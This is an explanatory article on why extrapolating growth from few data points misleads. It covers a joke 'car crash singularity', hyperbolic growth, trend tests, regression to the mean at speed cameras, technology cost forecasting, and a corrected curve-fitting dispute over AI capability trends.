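# Extrapolating growth from a few data points: why it gives absurd forecasts and what makes a growth model credible

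## How do three car crashes forecast infinitely many?

Extrapolation means estimating values outside the range of the data, usually by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. Demographers do this with populations, engineers with the prices of solar panels and the speeds of computers, and people who follow artificial intelligence with the abilities of AI systems. The formula behind the curve is a growth model, and it includes an assumption about how fast a quantity will change next, which matters most beyond the data. Some growth models have forecast decades of change fairly well, but others have produced absurd results, including a few in which a quantity becomes infinite on a particular day.

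A deliberately silly example shows most of how these forecasts work. On 1 April 2025, Richard Korzekwa posted a mock public warning online. In the 15 months he had lived in his house, two cars had crashed in front of it, 155 days apart. A third crashed a few hours before he wrote, 27 days after the second. Korzekwa extended the trend and announced a "car crash singularity" for the early hours of Monday 7 April, when the frequency of crashes would reach infinity. He reasoned that every car in the world would have to take part, including the reader's, because a car can survive only so many crashes.

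### The arithmetic of the joke

The second crash came 155 days after the first, and the third came 27 days later, on day 182 counting from the first. If we plot each gap against the date of the crash that ended it, a straight line through the two points falls by 128 days in 27 days, or about 4.7 days per day. At that rate, the gap shrinks from 27 days to zero in another 5.7 days, on day 187.7, which is the morning of 7 April. A gap of zero means that crashes are infinitely frequent.

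A commenter, keeping up the joke, objected to the straight line. It crosses zero and carries on into negative gaps, and the time between two crashes cannot be negative. The proposed repair is a respectable one that statisticians use all the time: take the logarithm of the gaps first, and fit the line to the logarithms. A straight line through logarithms means multiplication by a fixed ratio at every step, here 27/155, or about 0.174. The next gap is then 4.7 days, the one after it 20 hours, then 3.4 hours, then 36 minutes, and so on, always positive. These gaps form a geometric series, and the sum of infinitely many of them is the first gap divided by one minus the ratio:

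155 / (1 − 27/155) = 187.7 days

So the repaired model gives the same date as the faulty one. This is no accident of the numbers. Write a for the first gap and b for the second, with b smaller than a:

Straight line: a + b + b²/(a − b) = a²/(a − b)

Geometric series: a / (1 − b/a) = a²/(a − b)

The algebra works out this way because, in a shrinking geometric series, the time left until the end is always the same multiple of the latest gap (here, about 0.21). When such gaps are plotted against the dates on which they end, they fall on a straight line that reaches zero at the final date. So the commenter had rebuilt Korzekwa's model in different notation.

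The logarithm does fix a different defect, because it keeps every predicted gap positive. If Korzekwa had plotted the gaps themselves against the number of the crash instead of the date, his straight line would have gone from 155 to 27 to −101 days, putting the fourth crash 101 days before the third. But even with logarithms, infinitely many positive gaps can fit into less than a week.

The commenter also computed the sum for the 1.47 billion cars that exist, instead of infinitely many, and got 7 April again. The date stays the same because, in this model, all the crashes after the twelfth happen in less than a tenth of a second.

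Shrinking gaps alone do not produce this result. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on whether AI systems that build their own successors could set off runaway growth, proves a general rule for quantities that grow in steps. They reach infinity by a finite date exactly when the steps add up to infinity and the waiting times between them have a finite sum. Crashes meet the first condition because each adds one to the count. The forecast also meets the second, but it would not have if the gaps had been 155 days, then a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on. Those gaps also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the count would never reach infinity. The forecast would still be absurd, because the number of crashes would double about every 107 days and every car in the world would crash outside the house within roughly nine years.

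### Four rules for growth

The easiest way to compare growth curves is by their rule for the rate of change, meaning how much the quantity x gains per unit of time when it has a given size. Three of the common curves come out of one formula, which economists use often and which Ord takes as his starting point:

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here k is a positive constant and the power p determines the type of growth. With p = 0, the quantity grows by the same amount every year (linear growth). With p = 1, it grows by the same percentage every year (exponential growth), so its doubling time is constant. With p above 1, the percentage rate itself rises as the quantity gets bigger (hyperbolic growth), and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, called the singularity. The term describes a property of the formula and doesn't imply that anything in particular happens on that date.

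The logistic curve adds one more term, giving the rule dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/K), where K is the largest value the quantity can reach. While x is small, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x nears K, that factor shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The calculus textbook on MIT OpenCourseWare introduces the logistic equation because a constant growth rate carries a population past the point where the model is reasonable.

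In the table all four quantities start at 1 and at first gain 0.1 a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Growth | Rate of change | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 | Year 20 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.99 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Exponential | 0.1x | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 7.4 | 148 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.1x² | 1.25 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 100 | none | none |
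| Logistic | x(1 − x/10)/9 | 1.22 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 2.50 | 5.1 | 9.7 |

After two years the largest and smallest values differ by about 4%. At year 10 the hyperbolic formula reaches infinity, while the other three are still below 3.

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date because its doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. The linear quantity needs 10 years to double, then 20, then 40. The exponential one needs 6.9 years every time. The hyperbolic one doubles in 5 years, then in 2.5, then in 1.25, and those times add up to 10 years, just as the gaps between crashes add up to 187.7 days. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, a study by Sornette, Takayasu and Zhou of runaway prices in Germany, Hungary and elsewhere, offers a simple way to view any such singularity, in which each doubling time is the previous one divided by some factor larger than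 one. Ord retells an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on computer chips and work to make chips faster. If they take two years to double the speed, they then work twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and after four years, according to the formula, they work infinitely fast.

The table has no hyperbolic entry for year 20, although the formula for that row, 10/(10 − t), gives −1. NYU's *Blow-up* (2026), a set of notes for a course on differential equations, covers the same problem using the rule dx/dt = x² and a starting value of 1/3. The solution is 1/(3 − t), but it ends at the singularity at t = 3. The formula gives −1 at t = 4, even though the rule allows x only to increase. *Blow-up* also points out that a real quantity cannot become infinite, so the equation must have stopped being an accurate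 model some time before the singularity. Ord takes the same view of models of AI progress. He is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and he argues that a hyperbola can still be useful if it fits a long stretch of growth better than equally simple curves do, before some limit takes over.

In the crash forecast, the hyperbolic quantity is the frequency of crashes. The gap between crashes shrinks in proportion to the time left before 7 April, so the frequency grows in proportion to one divided by the time left. Every crash multiplies the frequency by 5.7, so the running total of crashes grows at a rate that is an exponential function of the total itself. Ord points out that growth under such a rule lags behind every hyperbola until the last moment but still reaches infinity. This is why the forecast total can be only a dozen crashes with a tenth of a second left.

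### From the feedback to the shape of the curve

Writers who fit hyperbolic curves to data often start from the finished curve instead of the rule for the rate of change:

x = A / (T − t)^q

T is the date of the singularity, A sets the scale, and q describes the shape. To see which rule produces this curve, begin with dx/dt = k·x^p, for p above 1, and move everything that contains x to one side:

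x^(−p) dx = k dt

Integrating both sides, and writing the constant of integration in terms of T, gives

1 / x^(p − 1) = (p − 1)·k·(T − t)

and therefore

x = 1 / [(p − 1)·k·(T − t)]^(1/(p − 1))

Smith and Moore (2004), in *World Population Growth*, set this derivation as an exercise, with 1 + r in place of p. Comparing the last line with the finished curve gives q = 1/(p − 1), so p = 1 + 1/q. A curve of the form x = A/(T − t)^q therefore grows at a rate proportional to x^(1 + 1/q), and its percentage growth rate is proportional to x^(1/q).

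The relationship between p and q is easy to get backwards. One online analysis of AI time horizons in 2025 (a time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes with 50% probability) correctly matched q = 1 with a rate of change proportional to x². But it then said that if progress speeds up in proportion to x², which makes the rate of change proportional to x³, the result is q = 2. The correct result is q = 1/2, while q = 2 corresponds to a rate of change proportional to x^1.5. A larger q means weaker feedback, because as q increases, p falls towards 1 and the growth becomes harder to distinguish from an exponential.

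Within this family of formulas, any amount of feedback produces a singularity. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, note that the percentage growth rate need only rise with some positive power of size, however small. Weakening the rule for the table's hyperbolic quantity from x² to x^1.1 moves the singularity from year 10 to year 100. An exponent of 1.01 moves it to year 1000, and an exponent of exactly 1 removes it. Outside this family, a rising percentage growth rate doesn't guarantee a singularity. Ord gives the rule dx/dt = x·log(x) as a counterexample. For values above 1, the percentage rate rises forever and growth overtakes every exponential, but x remains finite at every date.

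### Three separate faults

Several things are wrong with the crash forecast at once, and mending one of them leaves the others in place.

Three crashes give only two gaps, which is too little data. A straight line, or any other curve with two adjustable numbers, can pass through both points perfectly whether or not it describes what is happening on the road. It is doubtful that three crashes show a trend at all. The same problem occurs in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking essay from February 2026 that fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and predicts a date for the singularity in 2034, to the millisecond. One of the five, the share of code that the AI assistant Copilot writes, has two data points. The hyperbola has two free numbers for each measure, so it fits those two points perfectly whatever date is chosen.

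The choice of curve is arbitrary. The two gaps between crashes give frequencies of one crash per 155 days and then one per 27. For the week after the third crash, linear growth in frequency predicts 0.29 crashes, exponential growth predicts 0.33, and hyperbolic growth predicts infinitely many. All three curves fit the record exactly, and Korzekwa used the one that made the joke work. The essay on the Tuesday singularity openly does the same, rejecting exponentials because they take forever to reach infinity. A straight line fits four of its five measures better than a hyperbola does, and the date rests entirely on the fifth, a count of research papers about "emergent" behaviour. Serious work has the same problem. When Johansen and Sornette tried to fit singularities directly to short, noisy historical series, they found many solutions whose errors differed by a few percent at most, too little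 to choose between them.

The model also sets no limit on how many cars there are or how many fit on a road. Korzekwa's own premise rules out infinitely many crashes, because 1.47 billion cars that can each survive a finite number of crashes can produce only a finite number of crashes. Replacing the hyperbola with an exponential does not help for long, since the exponential forecast is harmless over a week but reaches about 10 billion crashes within a year. A longer record would not solve the problem either. If crashes followed the curve perfectly for a century, that would be good evidence about the curve so far, but the supply of cars would still run out before the singularity.

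## Can three events show a trend?

The shrinking gaps between Korzekwa's three crashes may mean that crashes are becoming more frequent. Or the street may be as dangerous as it always was, and the last two crashes fell close together by chance.

Statisticians model a street whose crash risk isn't changing as a constant-rate process, or Poisson process. Crashes happen at the same average rate throughout, and one crash doesn't affect the chance of another. The gaps between crashes follow an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are more common than long ones, so a constant rate produces more clusters than most people expect. Three crashes in 15 months averages one every 152 days, and at that rate about 16% of gaps would last 27 days or less.

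### How surprising are the gaps?

That 16% depends on the true crash rate, which nobody knows. We can get rid of the rate by taking the total length of the two gaps, 182 days, as given. If crashes arrive at a rate of r per day, the probability density for a gap of x days followed by one of 182 − x days is

r·e^(−rx) × r·e^(−r(182 − x)) = r²·e^(−182r)

The x has cancelled, so every way of dividing up the 182 days is equally likely. The chance that the second gap is 27 days or less is 27/182, or about 15%. Counting the equally lopsided splits with the short gap first doubles the chance to 30%.

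This leaves out the months before the first crash, which are some evidence for a trend. Korzekwa had lived in the house for about 456 days, so roughly 274 days passed before the first crash. The Laplace test, one of the oldest tests for a trend in events, can take this period into account. If the rate is constant, crashes are equally likely to fall anywhere in the record, so their average date should be near the middle. A later average suggests that the rate is rising.

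Lindqvist (2014), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, gives a separate version of the test for records that stop at an event. Korzekwa's record is one of these, because he wrote his post a few hours after the third crash. That crash marks the end of the record and its date says nothing about a trend, which leaves the crashes on days 274 and 429:

(274 + 429 − 456) / (456 × √(2/12)) = 1.33

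A normal distribution exceeds 1.33 about 9% of the time, but the normal approximation is rough with only two dates. The two crashes fell 182 and 27 days before the end of the record, a total of 0.458 of its length. The exact probability that two random dates would give a total that small or smaller is 0.458²/2, or 10.5%.

A test built for a different kind of trend gives nearly the same answer. In the power-law process, which engineers call the Crow-AMSAA model and use for machines that fail repeatedly, the event rate is proportional to some power of the elapsed time. The usual test for it divides the length of the record by the time from its start to each event, then adds up the logarithms of the results. By this test, a street with a constant crash rate would produce a record at least this suggestive about 11% of the time, so the crashes are weak evidence for a trend.

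The crash rate is just as uncertain. Three crashes in 1.25 years is 2.4 a year, but assuming a constant rate, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 7 a year. The count is therefore consistent with an average of anything from one crash every two years to one every seven weeks.

### How many crashes would be enough?

Failing to detect a trend in three events doesn't show that the rate is constant. Minitab's *What is a trend test?*, a help page for statistical software, recommends the constant-rate model when the test doesn't reject it, because that model is simpler. That is a sensible default, but here the test had almost no chance of rejecting a constant rate. Even if the second and third crashes had happened on the same day, the exact p-value from the Laplace test would have been 8%, above the conventional 5% threshold.

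In *Tests for an Increasing Trend in the Intensity of a Poisson Process*, Bain, Engelhardt and Wright (1983) measured how often six tests detect a real trend. They simulated each kind of trend 5,000 times and recommended the power-law test. In one steep trend, the rate rose from zero in proportion to time, which puts three quarters of all events in the second half of the record. The power-law test detected this trend about 62% of the time with 10 expected events, 90% with 20 and 99.5% with 40.

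A mere doubling is much harder to see. Suppose the rate grows exponentially and doubles between the start and the end of the record. The average event then falls 55.7% of the way through, instead of 50%. For the Laplace test to detect so small a shift 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of events has to be about

n = [(1.645 × 0.289 + 0.842 × 0.285) / 0.0573]² ≈ 155

Here 0.289 and 0.285 are the standard deviations of a single event's position without and with the trend, and 0.0573 is the shift. At 2.4 crashes a year, collecting 155 would take 65 years. With ten events, the test would detect the doubling only about 15% of the time. About 55 or 60 events are enough if the rate doubles abruptly halfway through the record and the analyst knows in advance where to split it, because the analyst can then just compare the counts in the two halves.

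Testing an extreme claim takes far less data. The crash singularity puts the fourth crash 4.7 days after the third, while at a constant rate of 2.4 crashes a year, the chance of any crash in that time is about 3%. A week without a crash would refute the forecast, and a crash on the predicted day would be better evidence for it than the whole record so far.

### Why the record stops where it does

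The 1-in-10 figure also assumes that nobody chose the record because of what it contains. But Korzekwa wrote his post because a crash had just happened, and people generally write about a run of accidents right after it happens.

How the end date was chosen can make a large difference. The record here ended with the third crash, at 15 months. If an analyst instead treats the 15 months as a period fixed in advance, the third crash counts as a very late event, and the exact Laplace probability falls from 10.5% to 1.6%. That mistake alone makes the same three dates look like strong evidence of acceleration.

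The correct version of the test allows for a record that ends at a crash, but not for someone choosing to end it there because that crash came so soon after the last. If a hundred households on streets with a constant crash rate each see three crashes, about 15 of them will see the gap between crashes shrink at least as sharply as Korzekwa did, and those households have a reason to post about it. Someone who sees the same gaps in the opposite order, 27 days and then 155, is unlikely to post that crashes are becoming rarer. Longer records give more chances to find such a drop. Ten crashes contain eight pairs of neighbouring gaps, and under a constant rate an average of 1.2 of those pairs will show a drop this sharp.

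### Accident black spots

Highway authorities face the same problem because they tend to put speed cameras where there have recently been many accidents. Some of those places are dangerous, but others have just had bad luck, which usually doesn't last. Accidents then fall even if the cameras do nothing, an effect known as regression to the mean. Maher (2015), in *If we want safer roads, we need higher standards*, illustrates it with golf. The ten leading players after two rounds of the Open Championship score about four strokes per round worse in the next two, because their early scores reflected luck as well as skill, and the luck doesn't last.

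One remedy is to discard the period that led to the site's selection and compare accidents after the camera was installed with those from earlier years. Maher finds this easy to understand but hard to apply, because the records often don't show which period the authorities looked at. For London's cameras, he had to go back five years and then found no significant effect. On Korzekwa's street, this remedy would leave no crashes, because the post included all three.

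The usual method is empirical Bayes, which the engineer Ezra Hauer brought into road safety. Hauer (1990), in *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"*, starts from two kinds of clue about how dangerous a driver or a road is: its own accident record and the record of others like it. His example is a Mr Smith, a 22-year-old driver in Ontario who had no accidents in 1984. Smith's own record suggests a rate of zero, which is absurd for anyone who drives. Men of his age in Ontario averaged 0.1152 accidents that year, and a sensible estimate for Smith lies between the two figures. The method takes a weighted average:

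estimate = w × (average of similar sites) + (1 − w) × (site's own count)

w = mean / (mean + variance)

The mean and variance describe the true accident rates of the similar sites, measured over the same length of time as the site's own count. If those sites are all about equally dangerous, the variance is small, w is close to 1 and the site's own count hardly affects the estimate. The count gets more weight when the sites differ widely. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026), which proposes a more elaborate model, notes that the US Highway Safety Manual includes the method and that state transport departments routinely use it. In the paper's worked example, a road with 4 predicted crashes a year and 12 observed gets an estimate of 7.5.

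The correction can change what a study finds. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, examined 62 fixed cameras on British roads with a 30 mph limit. Within 500 metres of the cameras, fatal and serious accidents fell by 34%. The national trend accounted for 5 percentage points of that and the cameras for 11, which leaves about 18 for regression to the mean. The 95% interval for the cameras' effect ran from a 26% reduction to a 9% increase, so the study couldn't rule out that the cameras had no effect on these accidents.

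In the same study, injury accidents of all severities fell by 26%, and the estimated effect of the cameras was a 25% reduction. Regression to the mean was much smaller for these accidents, at about 5 points, and a slight rise in the national figures nearly cancelled it. Larger counts probably explain much of the difference, because chance has more influence on a small count. In the three years before the cameras arrived, the sites averaged 15.9 injury accidents per kilometre but only 2.7 fatal or serious ones.

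Other camera studies have found corrections of very different sizes. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025) cites an analysis of 56 mobile camera sites in Northumbria, where casualties fell by 32% but only 7% was due to the cameras. Its own study of 49 sites in North Yorkshire compared the five years before the cameras with the five years after. Casualties fell by 130, from 339 to 209, and the study attributed about 120 of that reduction to the cameras. Regression to the mean has to be estimated case by case, because it doesn't always explain most of an improvement.

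The estimate depends on which sites count as similar. Allsop (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, mentions an analyst who was willing to correct for regression to the mean if someone could supply a suitable mean. The national evaluation that Allsop reviewed matched camera sites to other roads by traffic, length and number of junctions. But the authorities had also looked for a history of speed-related collisions when choosing where to put cameras. If that made the camera sites more dangerous than the matched roads, the method would have treated some of the real danger as chance and underestimated the cameras' effect. Hauer accepts that choosing a comparison group always involves judgement. If we learn that Mr Smith is married, for example, the average 22-year-old man is no longer the right comparison, but Ontario kept no figures for married drivers.

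### A better estimate for the house

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the records of similar houses are worth one crash in five years of watching. (In statistical terms, this is a gamma distribution for the crash rate, with a mean of 0.2 a year.) Empirical Bayes then amounts to adding this imaginary record to the real one:

(1 + 3) / (5 + 1.25) = 0.64 crashes a year

The estimate falls from the house's own 2.4 crashes a year to 0.64, which is the average of that rate, weighted 20%, and the similar houses' 0.2, weighted 80%. The three crashes still more than triple the estimate from 0.2, so they are good evidence that this house is in a worse spot than most. The 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 1.4 crashes a year, and the chance of another crash in the following week is about 1.2%.

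Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the information about similar houses as exact. Fawcett and Thorpe (2013), in *Mobile safety cameras*, found that empirical Bayes understates the uncertainty of its estimates compared with a fully Bayesian analysis. The estimate also depends on how much information the similar houses provide, as well as on their average. If that information were equivalent to five crashes in 25 years, which is also 0.2 a year, the estimate would be 0.30. If it were equivalent to only a fifth of a crash in one year, the estimate would be 1.4.

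## How fast do errors grow when a short series is extended?

A typical record of a technology's cost has 15 or 20 yearly figures, which is enough to fit a trend but not enough to find out how far such trends usually go wrong. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) therefore pooled the records of dozens of technologies, from transistors to beer, and measured how the errors of an extended trend grew with the length of the forecast.

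### A random walk with drift

Their model describes a cost that falls by roughly the same percentage every year. Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost, so that equal percentage changes become equal steps. Then

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + noise

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The noise is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. A shock has a permanent effect, because next year's change starts from this year's cost.

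Nobody knows μ, so the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes, which takes m + 1 years of data. The figures in the middle cancel out of this average, leaving the last value of y minus the first, divided by m. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster starts from the latest cost and adds τ times the estimated slope. The forecast then misses by

τ × (true μ − estimated μ) + the sum of τ future shocks

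The future shocks are independent, so their variances add up to K²τ. The estimated slope is an average of m noisy changes and has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies any error in it by τ, and therefore multiplies the variance by τ². Past and future noise are independent of each other, so the variance of the forecast error is

K²τ + K²τ²/m = K²(τ + τ²/m)

If future noise were the only source of error, a forecast four times as long would have twice the typical error. But the error from a wrong slope grows in direct proportion to the horizon. The two are typically the same size when τ equals m, where the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back. Beyond that, the slope error is larger.

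The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails than the normal distribution when m is small. On the logarithmic scale, the 95% range extends t × K × √(τ + τ²/m) on either side of the forecast, where t is the distribution's 97.5th percentile.

The table applies this to a ten-year forecast with an estimated K of 0.2, so the change in a typical year differs from the average by about 20%. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K is slightly lower for solar modules (0.15) and slightly higher for transistors (0.24).

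| Years of data | Yearly changes (m) | τ + τ²/m | t | 95% range: forecast multiplied or divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 20 | 15 | 2.09 | 5.1 |
| 11 | 10 | 20 | 2.26 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 2.78 | 21 |
| 4 | 3 | 43.3 | 4.30 | 289 |
| 3 | 2 | 60 | 12.7 | 350 million |

Even the top row gives a wide range. If μ is −0.1, the central forecast is that the cost will fall to 37% of today's level in ten years, but the range runs from 7% of today's level to nearly double it. With this much noise, 21 years of data cannot rule out a rise in cost.

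In the lower rows, most of the range's width comes from not knowing K. With three yearly changes and K known to be exactly 0.2, the range would be a factor of 13 either way instead of 289. Three changes can easily be almost equal by luck, which makes a noisy technology look steady, and the t-distribution widens the range to allow for this.

Korzekwa's crashes are too short a series even for the bottom row, because their two gaps give only one change. With m = 1 there are no degrees of freedom, so the method can't estimate the noise and therefore can't produce a range.

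### Thousands of forecasts from the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only the data available at a past date and checked against later data. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement. For each of the other 53, they went through the record year by year, estimated the slope and the noise from the latest five changes, and forecast every later year. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less. Five changes is a very short window, but a longer one would have left fewer forecasts to check.

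Transistor costs fell by about 40% a year and milk costs by 2%. To compare such different technologies, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's own estimated noise and by √(τ + τ²/m). If the model is right, all the rescaled errors should follow the same t-distribution, regardless of the product or the length of the forecast. The 6,391 forecasts overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than the same number of independent tests would. Farmer and Lafond therefore also ran the procedure on simulated cost records to see how large a mismatch chance alone could produce.

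The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts but were about twice as large. The likely reason is autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Some of the autocorrelation may come from the way the data are recorded, because a yearly figure is often an average over the year, and averaging a random walk makes neighbouring changes correlated. Farmer and Lafond extended the model so that a fraction θ of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. With θ = 0.63, the distribution of errors differed from the prediction by no more than chance would explain. Using simulations, they could reject θ = 0.25, and θ = 0 even more firmly. Setting θ to 0.63 widens the range in the table's top row from a factor of 5 to about 9.

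This match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to reproduce the size of the errors. Their estimates of θ from the individual cost records averaged only about 0.25, and they doubt that one value can be right for every technology. Some of the extra width may therefore compensate for other things the model leaves out. Still, adjusting a single number made the predicted errors match the actual ones at horizons from one to 20 years, which could easily not have happened. The forecasts were slightly too optimistic at horizons beyond 11 years, where there were fewer records to check.

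Farmer and Lafond repeated the exercise with windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 changes, and the errors shrank about as much as expected if each technology's average rate of progress stayed the same. This is better evidence on whether trends last, because if the rates had often changed, the older data would have been misleading and the longer windows would have helped less.

### Why a regression line looks too certain

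Most people extend a trend by drawing the straight line that fits the logarithms with the smallest squared error, rather than by using a random walk. The usual error formula for such a line assumes that each year's cost misses the line by an independent random amount, so a shock this year has no effect on next year's cost. A ten-year forecast then includes only one year of future noise, instead of the accumulated noise of all ten.

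If the cost follows a random walk, the usual regression formula gives far too narrow a range. A cost that has risen above the fitted line tends to stay above it for years, so 21 yearly figures contain much less information about the slope than 21 independent ones would. The formula also measures deviations from a line fitted through the middle of the data, so it understates how far the cost has moved. For a random walk with K = 0.2 and 21 years of data, it typically gives a ten-year range of a factor of 1.9 either way, but the correct factor is 5.1. Its 95% range would contain the outcome only about half the time.

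*Forecasting with Difference-Stationary and Trend-Stationary Models* (Clements and Hendry, 2001) uses simulations to study how the usual standard errors become unreliable when a forecaster picks the wrong one of these two models. Picking the right one is hard because the standard tests for a random walk have little power on short records. Farmer and Lafond favour the random walk mainly because it forecast better on average, especially over short horizons.

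The two models also start from different points. A random-walk forecast starts at the latest cost, while a regression forecast starts on the regression line, which may be well above or below that cost. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used regression lines to forecast the cost of solar electricity. Prices had recently risen above the long-term trend, so the forecast for the next year was a sharp drop.

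### Rival laws of falling costs

The forecasts so far depend only on time. They use a generalised version of Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The main alternative is Wright's law, from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft costs. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles, however long the doubling takes.

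Nagy and colleagues used hindcasts on 62 technologies to compare six such laws. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A law based on annual production, which represents economies of scale, did worse over short horizons. A formula by the economist William Nordhaus that combines time and cumulative production fitted past data well, but its errors on new data were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. They regard these errors as a sign of overfitting, in which a flexible formula fits the noise in past data as well as the trend.

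Moore's and Wright's laws perform so similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, and cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −w, then cost falls at a steady rate of w × r a year, as it does under Moore's law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated w at 0.380 and r at 0.318 for solar modules. The product is 0.121, which matches the rate of decline they measured directly from the price record.

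Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law a further advantage by supplying the production figures for the years it was forecasting, which a real forecaster would not have. Across 51 technologies, it still did only slightly better than Moore's law. Production fluctuates from year to year, but a running total smooths out the fluctuations, so knowing cumulative production adds little to knowing the date. The two laws would give different forecasts if a government suddenly doubled the production of something. Wright's law predicts that costs would fall faster, provided that production causes the savings, while Moore's law predicts that they would keep falling at the same rate. The data include too few such cases to show which is right.

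### Trends that break

Past trends don't guarantee future ones, and a sceptic could argue that over the next 20 years solar modules may get more expensive and coal cheaper. Farmer and Lafond agree that trends break, and their data contain several clear examples. Their hindcasts included those breaks, so the measured errors already reflect them, and the breaks were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. From 34 years of prices, Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. For comparison, they note that expert forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

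This is a good reply for technologies like those in the sample, but they are not typical of technologies in general. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, which excluded any product that failed after four years, however promising its early trend. Lafond and colleagues warn of a "strong sample bias" in their own data, which researchers had mostly collected from published studies of falling costs. As with the crash post, the selection depends on the outcome, since these records exist partly because costs fell.

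Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and petrol, because they failed a test for improvement. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of technologies that improve, but the test used each technology's complete record, including the years the hindcasts were meant to predict. A real forecaster with six years of data can't tell which technologies will still be improving in year 20. The hindcasts therefore measure forecast errors only for technologies that kept improving, so the true range for a new technology with a short record is probably wider than the formula gives.

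Later work from the same Oxford group keeps the statistical approach. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of the group's time-series models and sets out a research agenda, and *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to technologies whose use follows an S-curve. But the group no longer expects every cost to keep falling exponentially. *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) draws on Oxford forecasts in which the cost of solar power keeps falling exponentially, to between $3 and $15 per megawatt-hour in 2050. In the same forecasts, the cost of wind power levels off towards a floor of about $35, whereas a random walk with constant drift has no floor.

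## How can rival growth curves be told apart?

A random walk with constant drift grows or shrinks exponentially on average, so its error range is right only if the true curve is exponential. Forecasters who doubt that the curve is exponential usually fit several curves to the same data and keep the one with the smallest error. A 2025 dispute over AI progress shows how easily this comparison can go wrong.

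### Raw values against logarithms

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes estimates of their time horizons. Soon after METR added OpenAI's GPT-5 to its record, Valentin2026 (2025), a user of the forum LessWrong, fitted an exponential and several hyperbolas of the form A/(T − t)^q to the estimates in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*. The hyperbolas had much smaller errors, and their singularities fell soon afterwards, in November 2025 with q = 1, May 2026 with q = 2 and November 2026 with q = 3.

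Valentin2026 had also published his code, and another user, gjm, found a mistake in it. The code fitted the hyperbolas to the time horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms.

Suppose a curve predicts a horizon of 4 minutes for a model that measured 2, and 132 minutes for a model that measured 120. In raw values the second error is much larger, at 12 minutes against 2, and squaring the errors makes them 144 and 4. In logarithms the first error is much larger, because the prediction is off by a factor of 2 instead of 1.1. A fit to raw values therefore depends mostly on the few latest models, which have the longest horizons, while a fit to logarithms gives equal percentage errors equal weight. Both methods are legitimate, but a curve fitted to logarithms is at a disadvantage when the comparison uses raw errors.

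gjm refitted both curves and got these total errors:

| Curve | Fitted to | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola (q = 2) | raw values | 0.2088 |
| Exponential | logarithms | 1.2915 |
| Exponential | raw values | 0.1067 |
| Hyperbola | logarithms | about 6.9 |

The first two rows show the original, unfair comparison. When both curves are fitted to raw values, the exponential's error is about half the hyperbola's. In an earlier comment, gjm gave the hyperbola's error as 0.141, which is still larger than the exponential's. Valentin2026 checked the code, agreed, and added a correction to the top of his post.

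The last row is weaker evidence. gjm compared the 6.9 with the other errors in the table, which seem to be squared errors in raw values. A hyperbola fitted to logarithms can have a very large error by that measure, because its value changes enormously near the singularity. A fair comparison on logarithms would use the squared errors of the logarithms, which gjm didn't report.

Valentin2026's results pointed towards an exponential. The error kept falling as he raised the exponent q to 40, but he chose no value above 3, partly because similar exponents in physics are usually close to 1. A hyperbola with its singularity at time T has a growth rate of q/(T − t). At the higher values of q that he listed, each increase of one moved the singularity about 196 days later. If that pattern continues, the growth rate approaches 1/196 per day, or 1.86 a year, and barely changes over the length of the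 record. The exponential that gjm fitted to the raw values grows at 1.84 a year, so the best-fitting hyperbolas nearly matched it.

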